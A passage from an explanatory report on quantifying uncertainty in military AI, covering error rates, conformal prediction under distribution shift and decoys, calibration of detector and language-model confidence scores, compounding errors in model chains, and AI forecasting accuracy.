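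Precision measured on a test set can mislead just as badly, because testers deliberately collect launchers, which makes them more common in the test set than in the field. On a set of 100 launcher tiles and 100 empty ones, this detector would produce 90 correct alerts and one false one, for a precision of about 99%. The hit rate and the false alarm rate usually transfer to a new area more reliably than precision, which testers should recalculate with a base rate for that area. Since nobody knows that base rate exactly, they should calculate precision for a range of plausible base rates.

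Small errors in the false alarm rate also have large effects. If testers measured the 1% rate from three false alarms on 300 empty tiles, its Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. Over the whole region, that means between 34 and 289 false alerts and a precision between 6% and 35%.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that more than half of the system's early detections in Somalia were wrong. During one raid, though, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom everyone watching the video had missed.

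Low precision is tolerable when someone checks every alert. In the example, the detector cuts the analyst's work from 10,000 tiles to 118 and misses two launchers, which is a very good trade-off. The same detector would be far too imprecise for sending coordinates straight to a missile battery.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer for each output with a set of possible answers. It sizes the sets so that a target share of them, say 90%, contain the correct answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) presents the most common version, split conformal prediction.

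1. Train the network on one part of the labelled data and keep another part, the calibration set, out of training. Here the calibration set has n = 99 vehicles.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when the label y fits the image x badly. A common choice is 1 minus the network's confidence score for y.
3. Calculate s for each calibration vehicle with its correct label, and sort the 99 results from smallest to largest.
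4. For a target of 1 − α, take the k-th smallest result, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. For a 90% target, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. Call the 90th smallest result q.
5. For a new image x, output every label y for which s(x, y) ≤ q.

Suppose q is 0.97 and a version of the detector divides a total score of 1 among four labels. For the vehicle at the wooded site, it gives 0.92 to "missile launcher", 0.05 to "timber lorry", 0.02 to "fuel tanker" and 0.01 to "other". A label enters the set if its score is at least 0.03, so the output is "missile launcher or timber lorry". The lorry is included despite its low score because the network had given the correct label less than 0.03 for nine of the 99 calibration vehicles.

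The proof starts by ranking the new vehicle and the 99 calibration vehicles together, from the best-fitting correct label (1) to the worst (100). If nothing distinguishes the new vehicle from the others, it is equally likely to have any rank. Ignoring ties, its correct label is in the set exactly when its rank is between 1 and 90, which has a probability of 90%.

The argument makes no assumption about how the network works, so it holds even for a very poor network, though the prediction sets will be large. It also holds for very small calibration sets, with the same drawback. With fewer than nine calibration cases and a 90% target, k is larger than n, and only the set of all labels is guaranteed to meet the target.

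The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. The assumption fails if the calibration vehicles come from last summer's desert images and the new one comes from a forest in January.

### What a 90% guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees an average, and the average is over more things than users tend to realise.

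The coverage an agency gets depends partly on which cases happen to be in its calibration set. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) distinguishes the average coverage over many possible calibration sets from the coverage that one particular set delivers. Split conformal prediction guarantees the average, but an agency has only one set. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, its long-run coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%, even under perfect conditions. A few thousand cases would narrow this to about a percentage point either way.

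Coverage is also an average across all kinds of vehicle. Suppose 5% of the vehicles are launchers. The sets could contain the right label for 93% of the other vehicles and only 33% of the launchers, and overall coverage would still be 90%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that average coverage does not imply coverage for a subgroup. Testers can fix this by calculating a separate q for each label, but then they need enough labelled launchers to calibrate on.

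This weakness causes a second problem when the mix of vehicles changes. If the neighbouring state mobilises and half of the vehicles are now launchers, coverage in the example drops to 63%, although each vehicle looks the same as before. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) produced the same effect by resampling a test set to change the class proportions, and the guarantee failed even though the images themselves were unchanged.

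Finally, the 90% is an average over many outputs and does not apply to any particular one. In the region with 10,000 tiles, a method could output the single label "launcher" for the 118 alerts and "no launcher" for the rest. The set would contain the true label for 99% of tiles, but 85% of the sets containing only "launcher" would be wrong. An analyst who tells a minister that "there is a 90% chance that the vehicle is one of these two types" is therefore making a claim that the method does not support.

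### Why the figures are only approximate in defence

Binomial intervals and conformal sets both depend on field cases resembling test cases. Defence work strains that assumption in several ways at once.

Labelled examples of military targets are scarce. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians whenever they like, but nobody can do the same with Russian or Chinese missile systems, as Defense One pointed out in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Developers therefore increasingly use synthetic images, and a hit rate measured on synthetic launchers applies to real ones only to the extent that the images are realistic.

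Test labels can be wrong. Manson told The Wire China that Project Maven first used volunteers from the services to label its video. Their labels were inconsistent, and some volunteers became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the imagery. The project then used commercial labellers, with mixed results. If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect detector will score 95% accuracy, and a detector that has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes may score higher. Maven's team also had no measured error rate for human analysts, so it was hard to judge whether a given figure for the algorithm was good.

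Test images are also rarely independent. The 200 launcher images might show ten launchers, photographed 20 times each. Pictures of the same vehicle on the same ground tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of images per launcher and ρ measures how strongly the results for one launcher agree, from 0 to 1. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 200 images are worth about 19 independent ones, and the interval for the hit rate widens from 85–93% to roughly 69–97%. For language models the same problem appears when testers count errors sentence by sentence, since one misread report can spoil every sentence based on it. Conformal prediction suffers too. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves a guarantee for dependent data, but it subtracts several error terms from the target, and their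 size depends on how strong the dependence is.

#### New sensors and new terrain

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One, the program had worked well when the sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence remained at 90%. No confidence interval calculated from the original test would have contained 25%, however many images that test had used, because such an interval accounts only for random variation in which images were sampled.

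Maven had the same problem on a larger scale. According to Manson, algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was largely green and the objects were different. In Ukraine they could not recognise objects in snow or detect when a tank had lost its turret, and detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The scores recovered after the team collected new satellite images and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms, but that took time. These figures come from a journalist's interview without sample sizes or definitions of "accuracy", so they are best read as evidence that large drops happen.

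#### Ageing models

A network's weights stay fixed after training, but armies repaint vehicles, buy new ones and change how they park them, so a measured error rate can go out of date. Analysts should treat an old error rate with suspicion even if nobody has changed the software. Retraining produces a different network, so the old test results no longer apply.

Users can cause some of the drift. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes hidden feedback loops, in which users gradually come to select the inputs they prefer, so the inputs move away from the system's training data. The document also criticises the typical practice of training and testing models on only a few curated datasets, without safeguards for future scenarios.

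The US testing manual sensibly requires testers to keep an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. The set must represent operational conditions and include examples unlike the training data. Test plans must specify which measurements to repeat when sensors, data feeds or threats change, and must provide for detecting data drift promptly. But the manual explicitly excludes generative AI until procedures for it mature, so it does not cover the language model that condenses the forty reports.

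#### An opponent who chooses the cases

Snow does not care whether the detector works. An opponent does, and can search for whatever makes it fail.

If the opponent in the 10,000-tile example covers its 20 launchers with netting that cuts the hit rate to 30%, and sets out 50 decoys that the detector flags as readily as uncovered launchers, the analyst receives 6 correct alerts, 45 alerts on decoys and about 99 ordinary false alarms. Precision falls from 15% to 4%, and the detector misses 14 launchers. The number of alerts rises from 118 to 150, which the analyst could easily mistake for an ordinary busy week.

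Adding netting and decoys to the test set helps, and the US manual requires testing against both evasion (deliberate attempts to deceive the system) and tampering with training data. The measured error rate still applies only to the netting that the testers had. If the opponent learns which netting works and buys more of it, the field cases will be harder than the test cases because the opponent chose them to be. A measured rate is therefore a much less reliable guide to performance against a capable opponent than to performance in bad weather, and analysts who rely on one should state whether the test included deception.

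### How much coverage is lost

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) measured how conformal prediction behaves when exchangeability fails. It calibrated classifiers on 300 images for a target of 90%, then tested them on changed data from two datasets. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs, with natural differences between the calibration and test images. ImageNet-C adds noise, fog and other damage, at five levels of severity, to ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories.

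| Test data | Coverage without correction | Average labels per set | Labels per set needed for about 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 79.6% | 24 | 52 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 78.7% | 2.7 | 11 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 58.7% | 3.3 | 80 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 29.8% | 3.3 | 339 |

The third column is arguably more worrying than the drop to 30%. People often treat a large conformal set as a warning, because larger sets are supposed to mean more uncertainty. Between severity 1 and 5, coverage fell by almost 50 percentage points but the average set grew by less than one label, so an operator looking at the sets would have had almost no sign that anything was wrong.

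The last column shows how large the prediction sets would need to be to achieve their stated coverage, if someone had labelled new calibration images. At severity 5, a set would contain about a third of all the categories. The network's output is of little use at that point, and statistical correction cannot make it more informative.

Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026) report the closest measurement to the launcher case in *Multi-source conformal prediction*. They classified satellite images from 249 countries and regions into 62 types of place. They treated five continental regions as separate sources of data and, for each new image, calibrated on the source that best represented similar images. With a 90% target, they reached 88.6% coverage overall, though Asia and Europe were harder than the other regions. The typical prediction set contained about seven labels. The result is encouraging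 but has a large limitation, because the test images came from the same five regions as the calibration images. A detector calibrated in Africa and first used in Asia would face a harder test.

Many shifts do much less damage to the coverage guarantee. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that coverage changed by −0.7 percentage points on a set of online comments where the demographic groups mentioned had changed, and by +0.4 points on product reviews from new users and periods. The size of the loss depends on the kind of shift, and an agency can usually measure it only by labelling new data.

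### Repairs and the assumptions they add

The most dependable fix is to collect and label a new calibration set from the new conditions, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* recommends for each new setting. A hospital can do this in a few weeks. But if the targets are launchers under a new kind of netting, someone first has to find them by other means, and the opponent may change the netting again before 99 have been found.

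Most other methods use only unlabelled images from the new conditions, which are easy to obtain, but they all need an extra assumption that limits how the new cases may differ from the old. Hore and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee coverage for every possible new distribution unless its sets are uselessly large.

#### Weighting the calibration cases

Weighted conformal prediction gives more influence to calibration images that resemble the new ones. Each calibration image x gets the weight

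w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

where p(x) is how common such images were in calibration and q(x) is how common they are now. The method then uses the weighted scores to find the threshold, so that an image with weight 3 counts as three images.

If the weights are exactly right, this restores the guarantee under covariate shift, where the mix of images changes but the relation between image and label does not. For example, a vehicle with a given appearance is as likely to be a launcher after the shift as before it.

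Decoys break the assumption that the relation between images and labels stays the same. With decoys in use, an image that used to indicate a launcher may show something else. A weighting method compares only how the images look, so it could detect no change and leave the old threshold in place. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, note that most existing repairs handle only covariate shift, where the images change but their relation to the labels does not, although changes in both are more common in practice.

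Camouflage causes a different problem. Suppose that half of the new images show snow, but only one of the 99 calibration images does. That image gets a weight of about 50, and each of the others gets about 0.5. The effective sample size, by the usual formula (Σw)²/Σw², is about four, and the threshold depends almost entirely on a single photograph. If no calibration image shows snow, or netting, the correct weight is infinite and the method cannot correct for the difference.

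In practice the weights also have to be estimated. On ImageNet-C, estimated weights raised coverage from 58.7% to 71.7% at severity 3 and from 29.8% to 48.2% at severity 5, still far below 90%. On iWildCam they made almost no difference, with coverage of 80.3% against 79.6%.

Wang and Goel reduce the instability by capping the weights while estimating them, then raising the coverage target slightly to make up for what the cap removes. They prove that this works with a limited amount of data and show how to estimate the necessary increase. The method is an improvement when only a small share of the new cases have extreme weights. In the snow example, a cap of 10 would remove about 40% of the total weight, and raising a 90% target cannot make up for that. Their proof also assumes covariate shift.

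#### Methods for more general change

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* instead calculates an upper limit on the loss of coverage from unlabelled images and searches for weights that make this limit small. The better of its two versions reached 88.2% coverage on iWildCam, 93.5% at severity 3 and 84.0% at severity 5, but its sets contained 123 labels at severity 3 and 266 at severity 5. The method does not assume covariate shift, but its limit can be loose when the kind of change is unknown. It can also make results worse when there has been little or no change. The paper therefore advises checking for a shift first, a check that would probably detect snow but could well miss a good decoy.

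Recalibrating on the network's own answers takes even less effort. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) analyses this approach, which recovers some of the lost coverage by making the prediction sets larger. Its guarantee assumes a limit on the size of the shift. The danger is that a network that mistakes decoys for launchers will repeat the mistake when it labels the recalibration data.

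For gradual ageing, an agency can fix the weights in advance, for example by halving the weight of a calibration image for every three months of its age. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that the loss of coverage is then at most

Σ wᵢ dᵢ,

where wᵢ is the normalised weight of calibration case i and dᵢ measures how much the pattern of errors would change if that case and the new one swapped places. Old cases have large values of dᵢ, so giving them small weights keeps the sum down. This is a good reason to favour recent images, but nobody can calculate the sum for next month's images, because dᵢ depends on labels that do not exist yet.

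#### Learning from each mistake

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption about the data and relies on feedback instead. In a version that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, the method adjusts its working error level αₜ after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a 90% target and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the error level by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger. A success raises it by 0.001, so nine successes cancel one miss.

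The long-run share of misses then approaches 10%, but slowly, for any sequence of cases, including one that an opponent has chosen. With these settings, the proof guarantees only that the share is within about 9 percentage points of 10% after 1,000 cases and within about 0.9 points after 10,000.

The method also needs the correct label after every case, soon enough to use it. An imagery analyst may never find out whether the vehicle by the road was a launcher, and the cases that do get resolved are a biased sample, because they tend to be the ones someone thought worth a second look or a strike. The guarantee is also still an average over all vehicles, so it does not ensure 90% coverage for the cases that matter most. If launchers make up 5% of the traffic, the sets could omit the right label for every launcher and still meet the 90% target.

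## Confidence scores that a model gives for its own answers

Error rates and conformal guarantees describe whole sets of images. The confidence score of 0.92 on the analyst's screen applies to one vehicle in one image, so it looks like the figure the minister needs. Whether the analyst can use it that way depends on how the network produces the score and whether anyone has checked such scores against the true answers.

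### Where the 0.92 comes from

A detector that chooses between several labels first calculates a raw value z for each one. The softmax formula then converts the K raw values into scores:

score for label k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose the four-label detector calculates 4.5 for "missile launcher", 1.6 for "timber lorry", 0.7 for "fuel tanker" and 0 for "other". The exponentials are about 90, 5, 2 and 1, which add up to 98, so the confidence score for "missile launcher" is 90/98, or about 0.92.

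The four scores are positive and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the formula would give scores with those properties for any four numbers, including the outputs of an untrained network. The scores also depend only on the differences between the raw values, so subtracting 10 from all four leaves every score unchanged. A vehicle that fits all the labels badly can therefore get a score of 0.92, just as one that fits "missile launcher" well can.

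Training tends to push the scores too high. The network is usually given a penalty of −ln(score of the correct label) for each training picture, which is 0.083 at a score of 0.92 and 0.010 at 0.99. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that a network that already labels nearly all its training pictures correctly can still lower the penalty by raising its scores. It makes more mistakes on new pictures, and many of those mistakes also get high scores.

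Guo and colleagues compared a small five-layer network of 1990s design with a 110-layer one on photographs in 100 categories. The small network's average score closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy. Late in the large network's training, its error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on those pictures rose, so its accuracy improved as its probabilities got worse.

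### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, testers sort a detector's outputs into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of outputs that were correct. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score, and a perfectly calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. The following results, for 200 boxes labelled "missile launcher", are invented.

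| Score band | Boxes | Average score | Share right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 40 | 65% | 60% | 5 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 40 | 75% | 65% | 10 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 40 | 85% | 70% | 15 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 80 | 95% | 75% | 20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes n_b in each band b out of a total of n:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |share right in b − average score in b|

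This gives (40×5 + 40×10 + 40×15 + 80×20)/200, or 14 percentage points. The detector is overconfident, meaning its scores exceed its accuracy, and the gap is largest where the scores are highest.

In the third band, 28 of 40 boxes were correct, which gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%, so the true gap there could be anywhere from 3 to 30 points. The ECE also changes with the number of bands, and a low ECE does not make a detector useful. In a region where 20 of 10,000 tiles contain a launcher, a program that gives every tile a score of 0.002 has an ECE of zero but finds no launchers. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a 2025 paper on forecasting, similarly notes that a reliable forecaster is not necessarily accurate.

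Researchers therefore also report measures such as AUROC and the Brier score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart.

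Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose half the tiles in the test set contained launchers, and 92% of the tiles scoring 0.92 contained one. That score is then 11.5 times as common among launcher tiles as among empty ones. In the region with 20 launchers in 10,000 tiles, the odds that a tile with this score contains a launcher are 11.5 × 20/9,980, a probability of about 2%. If one tile in ten contained a launcher, the probability would be 56%. An analyst needs an estimate of the base rate to make this correction. A supplier's claim that a detector is "calibrated" means little unless the supplier also states what share of the test images contained the target.

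### Temperature scaling, ensembles and Bayesian approximations

Temperature scaling divides every raw value by the same constant, T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the launcher's score falls from 0.92 to 0.67. Testers choose the T that gives the lowest penalty on labelled images held out of training. This search takes a fraction of a second. In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% and beat several more elaborate methods on most image datasets.

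Temperature scaling is the obvious first thing to try, but it leaves the order of the labels unchanged, so the network makes exactly as many mistakes as before. Guo and colleagues also assume that new images come from the same source as the labelled ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large earlier comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift. The Air Force program that was right 25% of the time at 90% confidence had performed well in its original conditions, so a temperature fitted to data from those conditions would probably have barely changed the 90% figure.

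An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. The software averages their scores. If five networks give the vehicle 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.40, the average is 0.74, and the spread is a reason for an analyst to look again. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as using one. Disagreement between the networks is often informative on unfamiliar images, but all five learned from the same pictures. If none of those pictures showed a timber lorry with a covered load, all five may label such a lorry a launcher.

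Bayesian methods start from the fact that many different sets of weights w would fit the training data about equally well. The ideal prediction averages over all of them, in proportion to their probability given the data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so engineers approximate it. In one method, dropout sampling, they switch off a random selection of the network's units, run the image through, repeat this perhaps 30 times and average the results. This needs only one trained network but multiplies the running time. The result also depends on the assumptions built into the approximation. Like an ensemble's, it reflects only the training data, so none of these methods can provide evidence about a kind of decoy that the developers never photographed.

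### Getting a confidence figure from a language model

A language model applies softmax over its whole vocabulary each time it adds a token, so every token it writes has a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. This figure is hard to use as a confidence score because it shrinks as the text gets longer. A 300-token summary whose tokens each had a probability of 0.99 has an overall probability of only 5%. Different wordings of one answer also split the probability between them. A model might assign 0.40 to "a missile launcher", 0.35 to "a mobile launch vehicle" and 0.25 to "a lorry", so its top answer gets 0.40 although the two answers that mean a launcher total 0.75. Even 0.75 is only the probability that the model will describe the object as a launcher, which is different from the probability that the object is one.

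*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that suppliers of commercial models often withhold these probabilities, and cites evidence that training on human ratings of answers distorts them.

The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer, and it writes something like "I am 80% sure". This works with any model and takes almost no extra effort. But the model generates the percentage as text, just as it generates the answer, and no formula connects the percentage to the model's internal probabilities. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that the percentage may partly reflect how the prompt was worded.

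Repeated sampling takes more work. The software asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often each answer comes up. Since answers can differ in wording and agree in meaning, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty across meanings. In outline:

1. Generate several answers to the same question.
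2. Compare the answers in pairs, and put two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the share p of answers in each group.
4. Calculate the semantic entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, over all the groups.

If seven of ten answers mean "launcher", two mean "timber lorry" and one means "fuel tanker", the entropy H is 0.80. It is 0 when all ten agree and 2.30 when all ten differ. The method needs no retraining, but generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them can involve up to 45 pairs. For a one-page summary, a person or program must first split the page into separate claims and then test each one.

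Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that a fresh attempt would probably produce a different answer. It does this well, but many errors are not arbitrary.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Suppose an informant's report dates a sighting "03/06", meaning 3 June, and the language model reads it as 6 March. If it does so in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten were right. More samples would not reveal the error, because they only give a better estimate of how often the model produces each answer, and it nearly always produces "6 March". Finding the error requires information from outside the model, such as the informant's other reports.

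In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether semantic entropy could separate models' errors from their correct answers. They asked models trivia and science questions, drew 15 random samples for each question, and classed an error as self-consistent if all the samples agreed with the model's main wrong answer. AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, where guessing would give 0.5.

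That failure follows partly from the test's design, since the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. A result below 0.5 means that the correct answers varied more than the wrong ones did. The comparison of nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters is more informative, because the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Most of the errors that remain in a better model may therefore be ones that sampling misses. These were small and medium-sized models from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for the largest current ones.

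A second model can catch some of these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues used this small overlap to build an error detector that uses the internal values of a second model as it processes the first model's answer. This detector did better than one that used the first model alone.

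Hughes and colleagues likewise suggest comparing outputs across several models. But the low overlap in errors came from trivia questions, where models have different gaps in their knowledge, and errors on forecasts look much more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all tended to overestimate how likely events were. If three models agree that a neighbouring state will probably move its missiles, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent analysts. And if one of the forty reports contains planted false information, every model that reads it may repeat it.

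### Measurements on recent models

The results depend heavily on the model and the task. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and requested a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts the models had no way to find out. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

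Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, just ahead of a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105), though one volunteer is not much of a human benchmark. Five of the 15 models did worse than calibrated guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, came last at 0.367, and nearly all its percentages were either close to 25% or above 80%. The spread between models is wide enough to matter to any agency choosing one.

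*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) tested a task closer to sorting incoming reports, in which models read police accounts of road crashes and gave the probability that certain facts applied. Against human labels on about 2,400 items, GPT-5.6 Sol had an excellent calibration error of 0.0027. Claude Fable 5.1's was about ten times as large, at 0.0282, but still under three percentage points. Claude identified the facts more accurately, scoring 0.967 to GPT's 0.885 on a combined measure of precision and recall, so an agency that chose its model on calibration alone would have picked the less accurate one.

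These crash reports usually state the answer, but calibration also depends on how difficult the question is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A temperature or other correction fitted to easy questions could therefore worsen calibration on hard ones.

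#### Questions about future events

Intelligence judgements often concern future events, so forecasting tests resemble them more closely than other tests do. If the events happened after the training data ended, that data cannot have contained the answers.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all resolved after 1 October 2025. When the models expressed more than 90% confidence, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time, depending on the model. A calibrated forecaster would have been wrong less than 10% of the time.

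The paper's ranking of the models is less trustworthy. The prompt asked for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 must often have answered "no" and given its confidence in that answer. It gave a figure below 50% only once in 300 questions, which taken literally means that it predicted "yes" almost every time. Only 40% of the correct answers were "yes", yet GPT-5.2 was right on 65% of the questions. Its last place for calibration is therefore probably an artefact. In an analyst's report, "95%" beside "no launcher" could cause the same confusion.

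*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used a larger set of 3,000 questions from another market, Polymarket. The models saw only the question and could not search for news. On the roughly 1,500 questions resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Using the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the probability for every question would have scored 0.216, so the models did only slightly better than this baseline.

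Upgrading from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 made no clear difference. The newer model did worse by 0.009, even though its training data ran later and might have included some of the answers. The gap was much larger on geopolitics (0.229 against 0.102), but with only 34 questions, that could easily be chance. The six models also tended to go wrong on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.62 between the sizes of their errors. This is further reason to give less weight to agreement between them.

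A model without access to news is at a disadvantage, and no intelligence analyst would work that way. These results are better evidence about the percentages a model produces on its own than about what a complete forecasting system can do.

### How errors build up in a chain of models

The launcher report may pass through several models before it reaches the minister. Suppose a detector mislabels 10% of vehicles, a translation model garbles 5% of intercepts and a summarising model misstates 5% of its sources. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three steps are right for a given conclusion is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 81%. If they are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from 80% to 90%. These figures assume that each step's error rate was measured on the kind of input it receives in the chain. A summariser tested on clean English may do worse on garbled translations.

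Losing the detector's uncertainty can do more damage. If the imagery report gives only the words "missile launcher", without the detector's score of 0.92, the summarising model cannot take that score into account. It may repeat the words in all ten samples, with a stated confidence of 99%. At best, that figure reflects how faithful the summary is to the reports. If only 15% of the detector's alerts are right, as in the earlier example of the 10,000 tiles, a summary that is 99% faithful to one of them still has about a 15% chance of describing a real launcher.

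Repetition can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose one vehicle in ten at such sites is a launcher, and the detector's alert is ten times as likely for a launcher as for any other vehicle. The alert raises the probability that a vehicle is a launcher from 10% to 53%. If a later model finds the same alert in two reports and treats them as independent, it will calculate 92%. Each model in the chain could be perfectly calibrated on its own task, and the final figure would still be far too high.

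Hughes and colleagues describe a slower version of this, in which a biased model influences what data an agency collects, the new data share the bias, and the model then gives its predictions higher confidence scores. For instance, a detector that favours wooded sites could lead the agency to schedule more satellite passes over woods, and the resulting pictures would go into the detector's next training set. They recommend calibration, ensembles and Bayesian methods to keep uncertainty from compounding. They rely on interviews and earlier literature and do not measure the size of the effect. Their remedies improve each step in the chain, but none would stop a model from counting one alert twice. Testers can catch double counting by comparing the chain's final statements with known facts, which few test sets allow, or by passing each score and its source along with the text.

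### Will better models make the problem disappear?

There is good evidence that AI systems will narrow their gap with the best human forecasters. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The comparison extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024, which weakens it somewhat, but contests with new human forecasts support the same conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

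These scores reward good probabilities, so AI systems can produce them, contrary to the old claim. But the systems do much more than ask a model for a percentage. The top ForecastBench entry breaks each question into parts, searches for current information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model analyse the reasoning. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap extreme probabilities. Recalibration works because the questions get public answers within weeks or months, so developers can find out if, for example, their 90% forecasts come true only 80% of the time.

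An intelligence agency gets such answers less often, and sometimes never. Many of its questions are also of a different type, such as whether the neighbouring state would move its missiles *if* an ally deployed troops. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but says researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds, including conditional ones.

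A strong model can badly misjudge its chances of success on an unfamiliar task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that proved valid, its average stated chance was 61.7%. It solved nine (10.3%), a remarkable mathematical achievement but far fewer than it had predicted. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had answered 50% every time.

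The ranking was still useful. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave a confidence score of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. Perhaps the best way for an analyst to use an unchecked score is to choose which of 118 alerts to examine first, even when nobody should quote the score as a probability.

Training models to judge their own answers has limited benefit. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten openly available models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions similar to the training set, the predictions followed the models' accuracy. In other subjects, they instead followed consistency, meaning how strongly a model favoured one answer over the others. Such a model would give the misread date high confidence because it misreads the date every time.

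Analysts can only show that a model is well calibrated by checking its scores against cases with known answers. To establish within five percentage points that answers scored around 90% are right 90% of the time, they need about 140 such cases from current conditions for that score band alone. The Pentagon's 30-day adoption rule leaves little time to collect them.

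## Provenance: tracing an output back to its sources

When one alert from the detector reaches an analyst through two reports, the analyst can't tell from confidence scores that the evidence is the same, and has to find out where each report got its information. A provenance record lists these sources in advance, so anyone with access can trace a statement back through the documents, programs and people behind it.

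### Entities, activities and agents

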